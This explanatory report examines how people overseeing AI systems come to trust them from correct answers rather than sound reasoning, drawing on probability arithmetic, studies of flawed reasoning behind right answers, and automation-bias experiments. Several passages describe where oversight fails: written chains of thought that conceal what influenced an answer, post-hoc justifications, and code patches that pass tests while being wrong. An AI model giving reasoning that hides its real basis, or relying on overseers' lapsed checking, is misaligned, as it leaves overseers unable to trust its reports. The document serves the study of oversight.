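# How people who oversee AI come to trust it from correct answers rather than correct reasoning

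## What an overseer sees: answers, reasoning and a track record

Human oversight of AI means making people responsible for judging, approving or correcting what an AI system does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as deliberate work in which an overseer monitors the system's operation and output, and intervenes when a risk calls for it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. In practice, much of the work is looking at answers. An overseer can often find out whether an answer was right more easily than whether the reasoning behind it was sound, so results are the easiest basis for trusting the system.

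An analyst at a pension fund asks an AI system how much debt each company on a list must repay within two years. For the first dozen companies, she opens the accounts, follows the system's written steps and redoes the addition, and finds no errors. She then stops opening the accounts and only skims the steps, and by the thirtieth company she reads only the figure. In the steps she didn't read, the system took that figure from the previous year's accounts. The figure is right only because the company's debt happened not to have changed.

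The answer is the figure itself, which takes seconds to read. Finding out whether it is right requires ground-truth feedback, meaning information from a source other than the AI. Getting that feedback takes the analyst perhaps an hour in the accounts, but it takes someone overseeing a ten-year forecast ten years.

The written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is the series of steps the system shows with its answer. The analyst can see all of it, but testing a step takes her far more work than reading it. Reasoning is flawed when the steps do not support the answer, whether or not the answer is correct, as with the thirtieth company.

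The analyst cannot see the computation inside the model that produced the answer. She might take the written steps as an account of it and be mistaken. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that an explanation need not describe how a model reached its answer, and that a chain of thought can leave out factors that biased the result. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) refers to similar findings for recent reasoning models, whose written steps may not disclose what in the prompt influenced them. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the answer, but faithful reasoning is not always sound. A model might faithfully show a mistake it made, or it might recall an answer and then compose a valid derivation that played no part in producing it. An overseer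 can catch the mistake by testing the steps, but she can seldom tell from reading alone that a valid derivation was written after the model had its answer.

Her track record with the system is the sequence of past answers she has seen turn out right or wrong. She can recall it easily, but building it took a lot of work, and it stopped growing when she stopped checking. She opened the accounts for twelve companies and found the system right each time, so her record is twelve out of twelve, though by the thirtieth company it may well feel like twenty-nine out of twenty-nine. Checking gives her feedback, which matters a great deal. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to the quality of an adviser only when the researchers told them the correct answers.

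### Trust and reliance

Trust is the overseer's belief that the system will perform well, while reliance is acting on its output, for example by accepting an answer or approving an action. The analyst may think the system is mediocre but accept the thirtieth figure because her report is due at five. Or she may think it is excellent but still check the accounts because the fund requires her signature on every number. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway, one of them because it was the only option at two in the morning.

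*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that trust in the system correlated with following its recommendations (r = .425). Differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed them. People who trusted the system more also tended to use the underlying evidence less (r = −.29). They may have checked less because they trusted the system, or those who did check may have found reasons to trust it less. One participant described low trust coming first: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

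Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Thirty right answers about debt are weak evidence of how well the same system reads a lawsuit. An overseer who trusts its reading of the lawsuit because of those answers may be badly calibrated, even if she correctly judged everything she saw.

Overreliance means accepting wrong output. *Humans and Automation*, an influential 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, classed it as "misuse" of a machine. By this definition, the analyst did not over-rely on the thirtieth answer, because it was right, and an experimenter who counted only the wrong answers she accepted would find no fault with her. Her lapse shows up later, when a company refinances, its old accounts no longer match the new ones, and the same faulty step produces a wrong figure.

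Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice and discount evidence against it. The analyst would show it if she noticed a footnote that contradicted the system's figure but used the figure anyway. Complacency is monitoring a machine less than the situation calls for, usually after it has worked well. A complacent analyst would not read the footnote at all. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. But it is hard to determine how much checking a situation calls for. If a system has made no errors in a thousand verified tries, redoing every sum could be a poor use of the analyst's day, so a drop in checking doesn't by itself prove complacency.

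### Judging by outcome and judging by process

An overseer can judge an AI by outcome, comparing its final answer with the truth, or by process, testing whether the steps support the answer. Developers face the same choice when they train models, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two corresponding kinds of reward. An outcome reward is 1 if a verifier marks the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. A process reward adds up a score for each intermediate step. Outcome rewards take little effort wherever a verifier exists, but they do not show which step caused the success or failure. Process rewards provide that detail but take more work to label, and models can exploit them more easily if developers specify the scoring badly.

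A model can reach a correct answer by memorization, by a spurious correlation, or by a flawed chain of reasoning whose errors cancel out. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that final-answer accuracy cannot distinguish these cases from sound reasoning. The probability that a correct answer came from sound reasoning depends on how often each of these happens. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that labels on individual steps often reveal errors that don't show in the final answer.

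Looking at an AI's reasoning protects an overseer only if she tests it, and testing takes time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people checking the work of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. When participants explained why they thought an incorrect answer was correct, they often pointed to a "reasonable" process. They had looked at that process at a high level, without the details of individual steps. The most accurate display the researchers tried was organised around the outcome. People also took the longest with this display and went back most often to the agent's full trace, the record of what it had done.

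### Why many oversight schemes end in a sample

An analyst with thirty companies could check everything if she had to. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions. The one from Amodei and colleagues (2016) is about making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and the one from Bowman and colleagues (2022) is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. An overseer may therefore lack either the time or the ability to check the work.

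Bodkin and colleagues expect overseers to run out of time first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. On the scale used, "leads" means that the AI does most of a task while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can do this without understanding the work.

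The proposed methods give human overseers different tasks. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges the arguments instead of doing the underlying task. In recursive reward modelling, a hierarchy of trained evaluators does part of the judging, but it ultimately depends on human judgement. Process reward models score the intermediate steps of reasoning, and someone has to label those steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature to rank the three methods for agents in real use, partly because open-ended work often lacks steps with checkable answers.

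Many designs still rely on spot-checks, in which a person inspects only a sample of the AI's outputs. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, imagine a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. An expert could read all the pages too, but that would take a great deal of time for one training label.

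*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the clearest account of why checking a sample can be enough. Suppose a final output rests on many small judgements, each of which a human expert could make, and the AI states its answer to every one. Suppose also that the output is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the judgements would not change it. A wrong output then requires more than that fraction of the judgements to be wrong, so a verifier who checks enough of them at random will probably find an error. The argument fails if a single judgement can change the output, because the verifier would then have to check them all. Chen and colleagues defend the robustness assumption on the ground that human judgement is error-prone, so an output that depends on one judgement means little. That defence seems fair for a contract graded on general quality, but less so if a single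 clause could be ruinous.

Proofs of this kind define correctness by the human's judgements. Zhang and colleagues instead model a person who makes mistakes while checking, and whose reliability depends on effort, mental load, expertise and fatigue. The analyst's case suggests that reliability also depends on the person's own run of checks that found no errors.

### Where the question comes from

The worry predates today's AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described process plants and flight decks where designers automated what they could and left operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Bainbridge added, without citing an experiment, that operators will not monitor automatic equipment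 effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. She was cautious about remedies. Operators made to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are, she warned, and artificially raising the rate of computer failures would make them stop trusting the system. Her point about reasoning has held up best. When a computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. He can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable", and he has little basis for doing so if the computer was installed because human judgement was inadequate. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She wrote that an operator who must monitor the details needs a computer that decides by methods and at a pace he can follow, even if that is less efficient. A language model's written reasoning looks rather like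 what she asked for, provided it is faithful. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) supplied much of the vocabulary that researchers now use. They treated trust as an attitude, based on beliefs about a machine, that guides how much people rely on it, though workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect reliance. Three kinds of information shape this attitude. Performance is what the machine does and has done, including its reliability. Process is how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. People also infer one kind from another, and Lee and See specifically mention inferring the underlying mechanism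 from observed performance, as the analyst did somewhere between the twelfth company and the thirtieth. They thought that designs which help people draw such inferences could make trust more appropriate. But they warned, drawing on research into trust between people, that trust with a single basis can be volatile. An overseer who has only a track record is using information about performance to settle a question about process.

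Whether she is entitled to do so depends first on what a run of correct answers justifies believing about the reasoning and about the next answer. Probability theory can answer much of that question, but it cannot establish whether people go on testing the reasoning while the answers keep coming out right, how far a good record raises their confidence, or what happens to their detection rate (the share of real flaws that they report). If attention does fade, overseers and the organisations that employ them need to know what they can do about it, whether by choosing samples differently, supplying more feedback, or planting errors, which means inserting known flaws into the work to measure or maintain a checker's attention. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), empirical studies of oversight have mostly been controlled experiments on artificial verification tasks,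 and researchers have only begun to look at how people oversee AI in their actual work.

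## What a correct answer proves about the reasoning behind it

The analyst wants to know whether the system read the accounts properly, but she knows only that its figure was right. She can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to estimate the probability that the system's reasoning was sound. To do this, she needs to know how often its reasoning is sound, how often sound reasoning gives a right answer, and how often flawed reasoning does.

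### One correct answer

Suppose that 80% of the system's reasoning is sound. Sound reasoning gives the right answer 95% of the time (accounts sometimes contain misprints), and flawed reasoning gives it 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 rest on sound reasoning, and 760 of those are right. The other 200 rest on flawed reasoning, and 120 of those are right. So there are 880 right answers, and 760 of them have sound reasoning behind them:

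P(sound | correct) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.76 / 0.88 ≈ 0.86

She spends an hour in the accounts confirming one answer, and her confidence in the reasoning rises only from 80% to about 86%. She would have learned more from a wrong answer. Her confidence would have fallen to 33%, because only 40 of the 120 wrong answers come from sound reasoning.

The same sum is easier to extend in the form of odds. She starts at 4 to 1 in favour of sound reasoning. A right answer multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which sound reasoning is right divided by the rate at which flawed reasoning is right. Here that is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58, and the new odds are 6.3 to 1. The closer the two rates are, the less she learns. With her other assumptions unchanged:

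| How often flawed reasoning gives the right answer | Probability that the reasoning is sound, given a right answer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99% |
| 25% | 94% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 80% |

In the last row, a right answer is no evidence about the reasoning. As a system becomes more capable, its flawed reasoning may reach right answers more often, which would make each right answer weaker evidence that the reasoning was sound.

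The 60% is invented, but *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, provides a measured figure to compare it with. Among the reasoning traces with at least one step that departed from the text, 49.5% still reached the correct answer, and using that figure instead of 60% gives 88%. In some of those traces, the model used a memorized fact that happened to agree with the expected answer. In others it made a mistake and then partly corrected itself, which an overseer might reasonably forgive.

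### A run of correct answers

Repeating the multiplication for every answer in the track record is valid only if the same method produced them all. Suppose the system reasons well on some companies and badly on others, more or less at random, and the analyst already knows the 80% figure. Then each right answer has an 86% chance of resting on sound reasoning, regardless of how many other answers are right. Among twenty right answers, she should expect two or three to have come from flawed reasoning.

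If the system does use one method throughout, the evidence can accumulate very fast. Twenty right answers favour a method that is right 95% of the time over one that is right 60% of the time by nearly 10,000 to 1. But a method that failed on two companies in five would almost certainly have given a wrong answer in her first dozen checks, so she has to worry about a shortcut that works on the cases she sees.

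Suppose a sound method is always right, while a shortcut is right 95% of the time on familiar cases and 50% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Carrying over last year's figure is roughly this kind of shortcut, since it works as long as companies' debts stay the same. The sound method will get twenty familiar cases right, and the shortcut will get all twenty right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A clean record on those twenty cases therefore favours the sound method by only 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8 to 1.

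After twenty right answers on familiar cases, an analyst who began with even odds would be 74% confident that the method is sound. She should expect an almost 99% chance of a right answer on the next familiar case, but only an 87% chance on the next unfamiliar one. Two right answers on unfamiliar cases would favour the sound method by 4 to 1, which is stronger evidence than the twenty familiar cases gave her. Five would favour it by 32 to 1, and she would need 68 right answers on familiar cases to match that.

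She can also set the method aside and ask how often the system makes errors. If the true error rate were 14%, twenty answers in a row would all be correct about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), and less often at any higher error rate. So after twenty answers with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 14%. For n answers with no errors, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is reasonably large. The analyst checked twelve companies, so her bound is 22%. To lower it to 1%, she would need to check 299 answers and find no errors.

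The bound covers only the answers she verified. It assumes that the checked cases resemble the ones she will rely on and that her checks catch every error. If they catch only half, the bound after twenty clean checks doubles to 28%. It also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 14%, because that probability also depends on what she believed beforehand. If she began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next answer is wrong after n clean ones as 1/(n + 2), which is 4.5% after twenty.

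A good record is therefore evidence of accuracy on similar cases, and a long one can be strong evidence. It is much weaker evidence about the method, or about accuracy on cases of a different kind. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 mechanics problems and then made an impossible version of each by changing a given value or assumption. Three recent models, whose initial instructions did not warn them that a problem might be faulty, failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. Seeing those models solve valid problems, however many, would have given an engineer no grounds for predicting that number.

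### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays when it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

cost of the check < probability of an error × detection rate × loss from an uncaught error

Suppose an hour spent checking a figure against the accounts costs the fund $80, the analyst catches 80% of errors when she checks, and a wrong figure in the report would cost $5,000. Checking costs as much as it is expected to save when the probability of an error is 80 / (0.8 × 5,000), or 2%. She should check the figure if an error is more likely than that, and accept it if an error is less likely.

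Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of when to stop, though it ignores any errors that her own checks missed. After twelve clean checks, the chance of an error on the next company is 1 in 14 and a check is worth about $286, which is more than it costs, so she stopped too early. After 48 clean checks, the chance is 1 in 50 and a check is worth exactly what it costs, so stopping is rational. If the loss from an error were $500, she could have stopped after three companies, but if it were $500,000 she should go on for nearly 5,000.

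The scoring of the Spanish medical residency exam poses much the same problem. A right answer earns three points, a wrong one loses one and a blank scores zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 25%. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware. The models never gained by leaving a question blank, because even the tenth of their answers with the lowest confidence were right 29% to 47% of the time. The break-even point is b / (a + b), where a is the reward for a right answer and b is the penalty for a wrong one. In a clinic, where acting on a wrong recommendation can do far more harm than deferring to a doctor, the break-even point moves towards 100%. A hospital could therefore sensibly check every answer a system gives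 about a patient, even if it would let the same system guess in an exam.

So far the analyst has counted only the loss from an error in the current answer. Suppose she already knows that the thirtieth figure is right and is deciding whether to test the steps behind it. The probability of an error in the figure is zero, so by the rule above the test is worth nothing. Even a careful overseer who applies the rule one answer at a time will never test the reasoning behind an answer she knows is right.

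That test is valuable because it can prevent errors in later answers. Suppose 5 of the next 100 companies will refinance, and a system that carries over last year's figures would get all five wrong, at a total cost of $25,000. If the analyst thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the system works this way, and testing the steps would expose it four times in five, the test is worth about $1,000 and costs her $80. The full rule therefore needs another term on the right-hand side for what she learns from the check about later answers. That term is hard to estimate and easy to leave out, especially when the person paying for the check won't suffer from the later errors.

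An overseer who stops checking also loses the means of finding out that stopping was a mistake. The analyst's estimate doesn't change after she stops checking the accounts, even if the developer updates the model or the mix of companies changes. An overseer who trusts the system too little keeps checking and corrects her view as she sees more right answers, but one who trusts it too much stops checking and has nothing to correct her view until an error comes to light some other way. So among people who follow the rule faithfully, the mistakes that last will tend to come from overconfidence.

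### How often right answers come from flawed reasoning

How often flawed reasoning lies behind a correct answer varies greatly with the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the mathematics problems in MATH-500 and on preference judgments, in which a model reads two responses to a request, writes a critique and picks the better response. In mathematics, the probability of a mismatch between the answer and the reasoning was "extremely low across all models". In preference judgments, the critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

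A preference judgment has only two possible answers, so a model that doesn't know why one response is better will still be right half the time. A critique could be counted as flawed even if it was true, because an AI grader compared it with one written by a person, and a model could fail by raising a trivial point and missing the main fault. This kind of grading was right roughly nine times in ten in a check on 49 hand-labelled samples.

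The reassuring result for mathematics weakens when graders require a complete proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked more than 5,000 proofs written by AI. Most of the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or been finalists in their countries' selection for it. For one set of competition problems, they checked whether solutions with correct final answers also had valid proofs. When a valid proof was required too, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. The two models had similar final-answer accuracy, so an overseer who saw only those scores could not have detected this difference. The grading seems reliable, since two judges marking the same proof agreed about 90% of the time.

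*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that logical gaps often invalidated proofs whose final answer was correct. These gaps were the most common fault, with an average failure rate of 85% across models. Larger models gave correct answers more often, but their rate of correct answers with valid steps did not rise as steadily.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, catalogued the ways a model can reach a right answer by unsound reasoning. It may test a rule on three numbers and conclude that it holds for all numbers, or divide by x without checking that x isn't zero. One of their examples is reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. They then gave stronger models 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound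 in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27, Claude 4 Sonnet's in 11 of 26 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These rates don't apply to mathematics in general, because the questions were chosen for being prone to this failure. The results do suggest that stronger models fail this way less often but still do it.

Some reported rates are much higher, but they may overstate the problem. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of right answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Even on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the average was 55%, which is hard to reconcile with a rate described as "extremely low". However, the models were small, and an automatic score decided which reasoning was flawed, using a cut-off that the researchers chose. Automatic checkers raise many false alarms. For *Scaling Evaluation-Time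 Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), researchers read 90 mathematics solutions that had the right answer but contained a step that an AI checker had flagged as faulty. The flagged step contained a real error in 44% of them. If other checkers are about as unreliable, more than half of the flawed reasoning they report could be false alarms.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked four models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option in a medical exam question. The best model dismissed at least one wrong option for a clinically unsound reason in 13% of the questions it answered correctly, and the worst did so in 38%. One model correctly chose lung cancer as the cause of a patient's newly clubbed fingers, but ruled out pulmonary fibrosis by wrongly claiming that it doesn't usually cause clubbing. The models' stated confidence didn't help identify which correct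 answers came with unsound reasons. An AI judge graded the reasons without a physician checking its work, and it sometimes misread double negatives, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

Rates of flawed reasoning vary widely across other medical studies. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, describes a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its reasoning traces. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found reasoning errors in only 8.8% of 1,008 graded evaluations, and in 1.7% for the best models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Those evaluations covered both right and wrong answers. Some of this variation must come from the graders' standards, since one clumsy sentence in a long trace can count as an incorrect step.

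A lenient check on final answers can let bad reasoning through. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) re-marked a benchmark of medical calculations that had accepted any final number within 5% of the correct answer. When they marked the choice of formula, the values taken from the patient's notes and the arithmetic separately, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. They also tightened the tolerance for rounding, so bad reasoning does not account for the whole drop.

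An AI's code is usually judged correct if its patch, a proposed change to a program, passes a set of tests. Passing shows only that the patch works in the situations the tests cover. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier counts of patches that were wrong but passed the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks. Aleithan and colleagues put the share at 12.75% for one system, and the other count put it at an average of 7.8% across three systems. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added harder tests and examined 100 patches that had passed the original tests but failed the new ones. The logic was fundamentally incorrect in 47 of them, and another 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

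Harder tests also give some wrong results. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reviewed 60 patches that the harder tests had rejected and found 8 of them acceptable. Most of the 8 had failed because a test required a detail, such as a particular name, that the task had never specified. Of 30 patches that had passed both sets of tests, 3 were wrong.

Across these tasks, the share of correct answers that come with flawed reasoning ranges from almost zero to more than two thirds. The highest rates come mostly from small models or strict graders, and most of the models tested are from 2025 or earlier. For capable models, 10% to 30% seems a fair working guess on multiple-choice medical questions and preference judgments. The rate should be lower for math problems with a definite numerical answer, unless the overseer needs the proof as well as the number.

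### Where guessing is hopeless

Someone might object that the invented 60% is too high. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that a mathematical problem has so many possible answers that a correct one strongly implies correct reasoning. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right one time in a thousand. If flawed reasoning did no better than that, a single right answer would raise the analyst's confidence in the reasoning from 80% to 99.97%.

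The likelihood ratio depends on how often flawed reasoning gives the right answer. A large number of possible answers keeps that rate low only if the model picks among them at random, and flawed reasoning is rarely a blind guess. A company's debt could be any of millions of figures, but a model that repeats last year's figure will often be right. Similarly, someone who simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes is following an invalid method, not guessing, and gets the correct answer of 1/4.

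A model can also produce a correct answer from memory. Mang and colleagues had their small model answer competition problems without writing any reasoning, then looked at its top 64 answers. The correct one was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Sixty-four random guesses at an AIME problem would include the right number about 6% of the time. The correct answer appeared most often, 83% of the time, on problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the right result with no valid derivation, compared with 63% for other kinds of unsound solution. Mang and colleagues think memorization from training is a likely contributor, but they reached that view mainly by ruling out other explanations, and having an answer among 64 candidates is much weaker than knowing it.

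The objection therefore holds when a problem is new to the model, has many possible answers and can't be solved by a shortcut. Under those conditions, an overseer can infer a lot about the model's reasoning from a correct answer. But she needs to know that all three conditions hold, and she can usually judge only the number of possible answers by looking at the problem. Most of the track record she relies on will come from familiar work, which is also where a model can best use memory and habit to get the right answer.

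### What reading the steps can add

If a correct answer is weak evidence about the reasoning, overseers can read the reasoning itself. Experiments can measure how often people catch a flawed step when the answer is right. But even someone who catches every flaw may not learn how the AI reached its answer, because the written steps may not be the ones that produced it.

Mang and colleagues' result suggests that if a model can often find the answer without writing any steps, the steps it does write may contribute little. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested faithfulness directly on clinical questions with six models. Right answers scored 0.21 on average and wrong answers 0.40, and right answers scored lower for every model. Questions that the models got right more often also tended to have lower scores. The paper's explanation is that a model can reach a correct answer by a shortcut and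 then justify it in plausible clinical language. This fits easy questions especially well, since a model that already knows the answer has little use for the steps. If the pattern holds elsewhere, written reasoning is least informative about how a model reached its answers where the model has the best track record. This is one study of one field, though, and a low score does not mean that the written reasons were medically wrong.

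Asking a model for reasons can also change its answers. When Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues required a reason for every option, three of the four models they tested were 4 to 5 percentage points less accurate than when giving only an answer, and the fourth was 15 points less accurate. If a hospital inspected explained answers during a trial and then used the system without explanations, it would be using a somewhat different system from the one it had inspected.

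Checking a system's written steps is still useful when they are unfaithful to how it reached its answer, because a valid derivation from true premises guarantees its conclusion. If the analyst follows the steps through the accounts and they hold, the thirtieth figure is right, even if the system took it from last year's accounts and wrote the steps afterwards. But she can't conclude that the system will use the same method for the thirty-first figure unless the steps are faithful as well as sound.

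She can learn something about the method without trusting the written steps, by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues did this with 171 exam questions that each came with a clinical image. One model answered 67.8% of them correctly with the right image, 69.6% with no image and 67.3% with an image from a different question. It answered more than half of the questions correctly under all three conditions, evidently using only the text.

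## Laboratory studies of people monitoring reliable machines

An overseer can learn about a system's method only if she keeps testing it after its answers start coming out right. In the early 1990s, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began measuring whether people do this. They used simulated cockpits and factories, where they could control when the machine failed and count how often people noticed.

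### Failures that people miss

Most later work builds on an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Forty people took part in two experiments with a desktop flight simulation, over four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, each person steered with a joystick and managed the fuel, while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected any fault. When the system missed a fault, the person had to notice and correct it by hand. For some participants, the system caught the same share of faults throughout, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

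People noticed 82% of the failures when the system's reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the other experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly every failure however reliable the system was. So people could recognise failures, but they missed more of them when they had other work to do.

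This experiment compared machines whose reliability stayed constant with machines whose reliability changed, so it doesn't by itself show that people pay less attention to a more reliable machine. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) tested different levels of reliability and found that people caught a smaller share of failures as reliability rose.

Real cockpit automation is more reliable than a machine that misses one fault in eight. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once, either early or late in a half-hour session. Only about half of the participants who also had to steer and manage fuel noticed the failure, and they were less likely to notice it when it came late. That figure is rough because each person had only one failure to catch or miss.

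Foroughi and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in *Near-Perfect Automation*, using a newer task. Seventy-three people spent 40 minutes supervising automated searches of three sensor feeds. The automation made two mistakes, missing one target and raising one false alarm. About 34% of participants caught the missed target and 67% caught the false alarm. Trust fell among people who noticed a mistake and rose among those who didn't. An overseer who overlooks an error will count it as a success, so the automation's record can look better to her because she has become worse at checking it.

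### Errors with an imperfect aid

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error that people make when a machine misleads them. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't warn them about, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured how often people miss events that a computer aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong directives. They had 80 students fly a simple simulator, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They told this half that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and the map were always right. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the research, the aid was silent at 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive at 6 others. Students with the aid missed an average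 of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same 6 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong directives (65%), and only one student followed none, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy could therefore easily miss the new kinds of error.

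These students underestimated the aid's reliability, yet they still relied on its output when it was wrong. The aid announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directives by about as much. The students who felt most strongly that the aid had relieved them of responsibility also tended to follow more of its wrong directives (r = .66). They answered the question about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

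In a second experiment, Skitka tested remedies on 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's directives, others learned that they had to, and a third group also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of 6, with no reliable difference between conditions. In the published account (2000), Skitka and colleagues reported that explaining automation bias did reduce commission errors. This may be because a warning helps people question a message they see, whereas omission errors happen when the aid gives no message.

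### How trust moves after faults

These experiments counted errors, and most measured trust only afterwards or not at all. Lee and Moray (1992) tracked trust as it changed. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants did 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. Lee and Moray introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

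In the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that a fault lowered trust for several trials. Lee and Moray therefore modelled trust on each trial as depending on trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In such a model, a single bad trial lowers trust on the trials that follow, by less each time, and trust recovers as good trials accumulate.

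Two faults are too few to measure precisely how much more a failure lowers trust than a success raises it. Yang and colleagues recorded far more faults by having 75 people try to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In each of 40 trials, participants chose a picture, saw the aid's advice, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

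| What happened | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Right advice, person right both times | +1.2 |
| Right advice, person wrong both times | +1.6 |
| Right advice, person switched to the right answer | +1.9 |
| Wrong advice, person right both times | −3.7 |
| Wrong advice, person wrong both times | −4.2 |
| Wrong advice, person switched to the wrong answer | −5.0 |

A failure thus moved trust about three times as far as a success. Bayes' rule calls for a similar imbalance. If someone treats the aid's reliability as an unknown constant and currently estimates it at p, a failure should lower her estimate p / (1 − p) times as far as a success raises it. The ratio is 2.3 for an aid that is right 70% of the time, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. The comparison is only loose because a trust rating isn't a probability, but if it holds even roughly, people using the best aid gave its failures too little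 weight relative to its successes.

The last and fourth rows of the table are more directly relevant to judging by outcome. In both, the person began with the right answer and the aid gave wrong advice. Trust fell by 5.0 points when the person followed the advice and by 3.7 when the person ignored it, although the aid had made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because people partly forgave an error that did no harm. An overseer might also forgive unsound reasoning that happens to produce a correct figure, since that error has done no harm yet. The experiment didn't test this, because the aid showed no reasoning.

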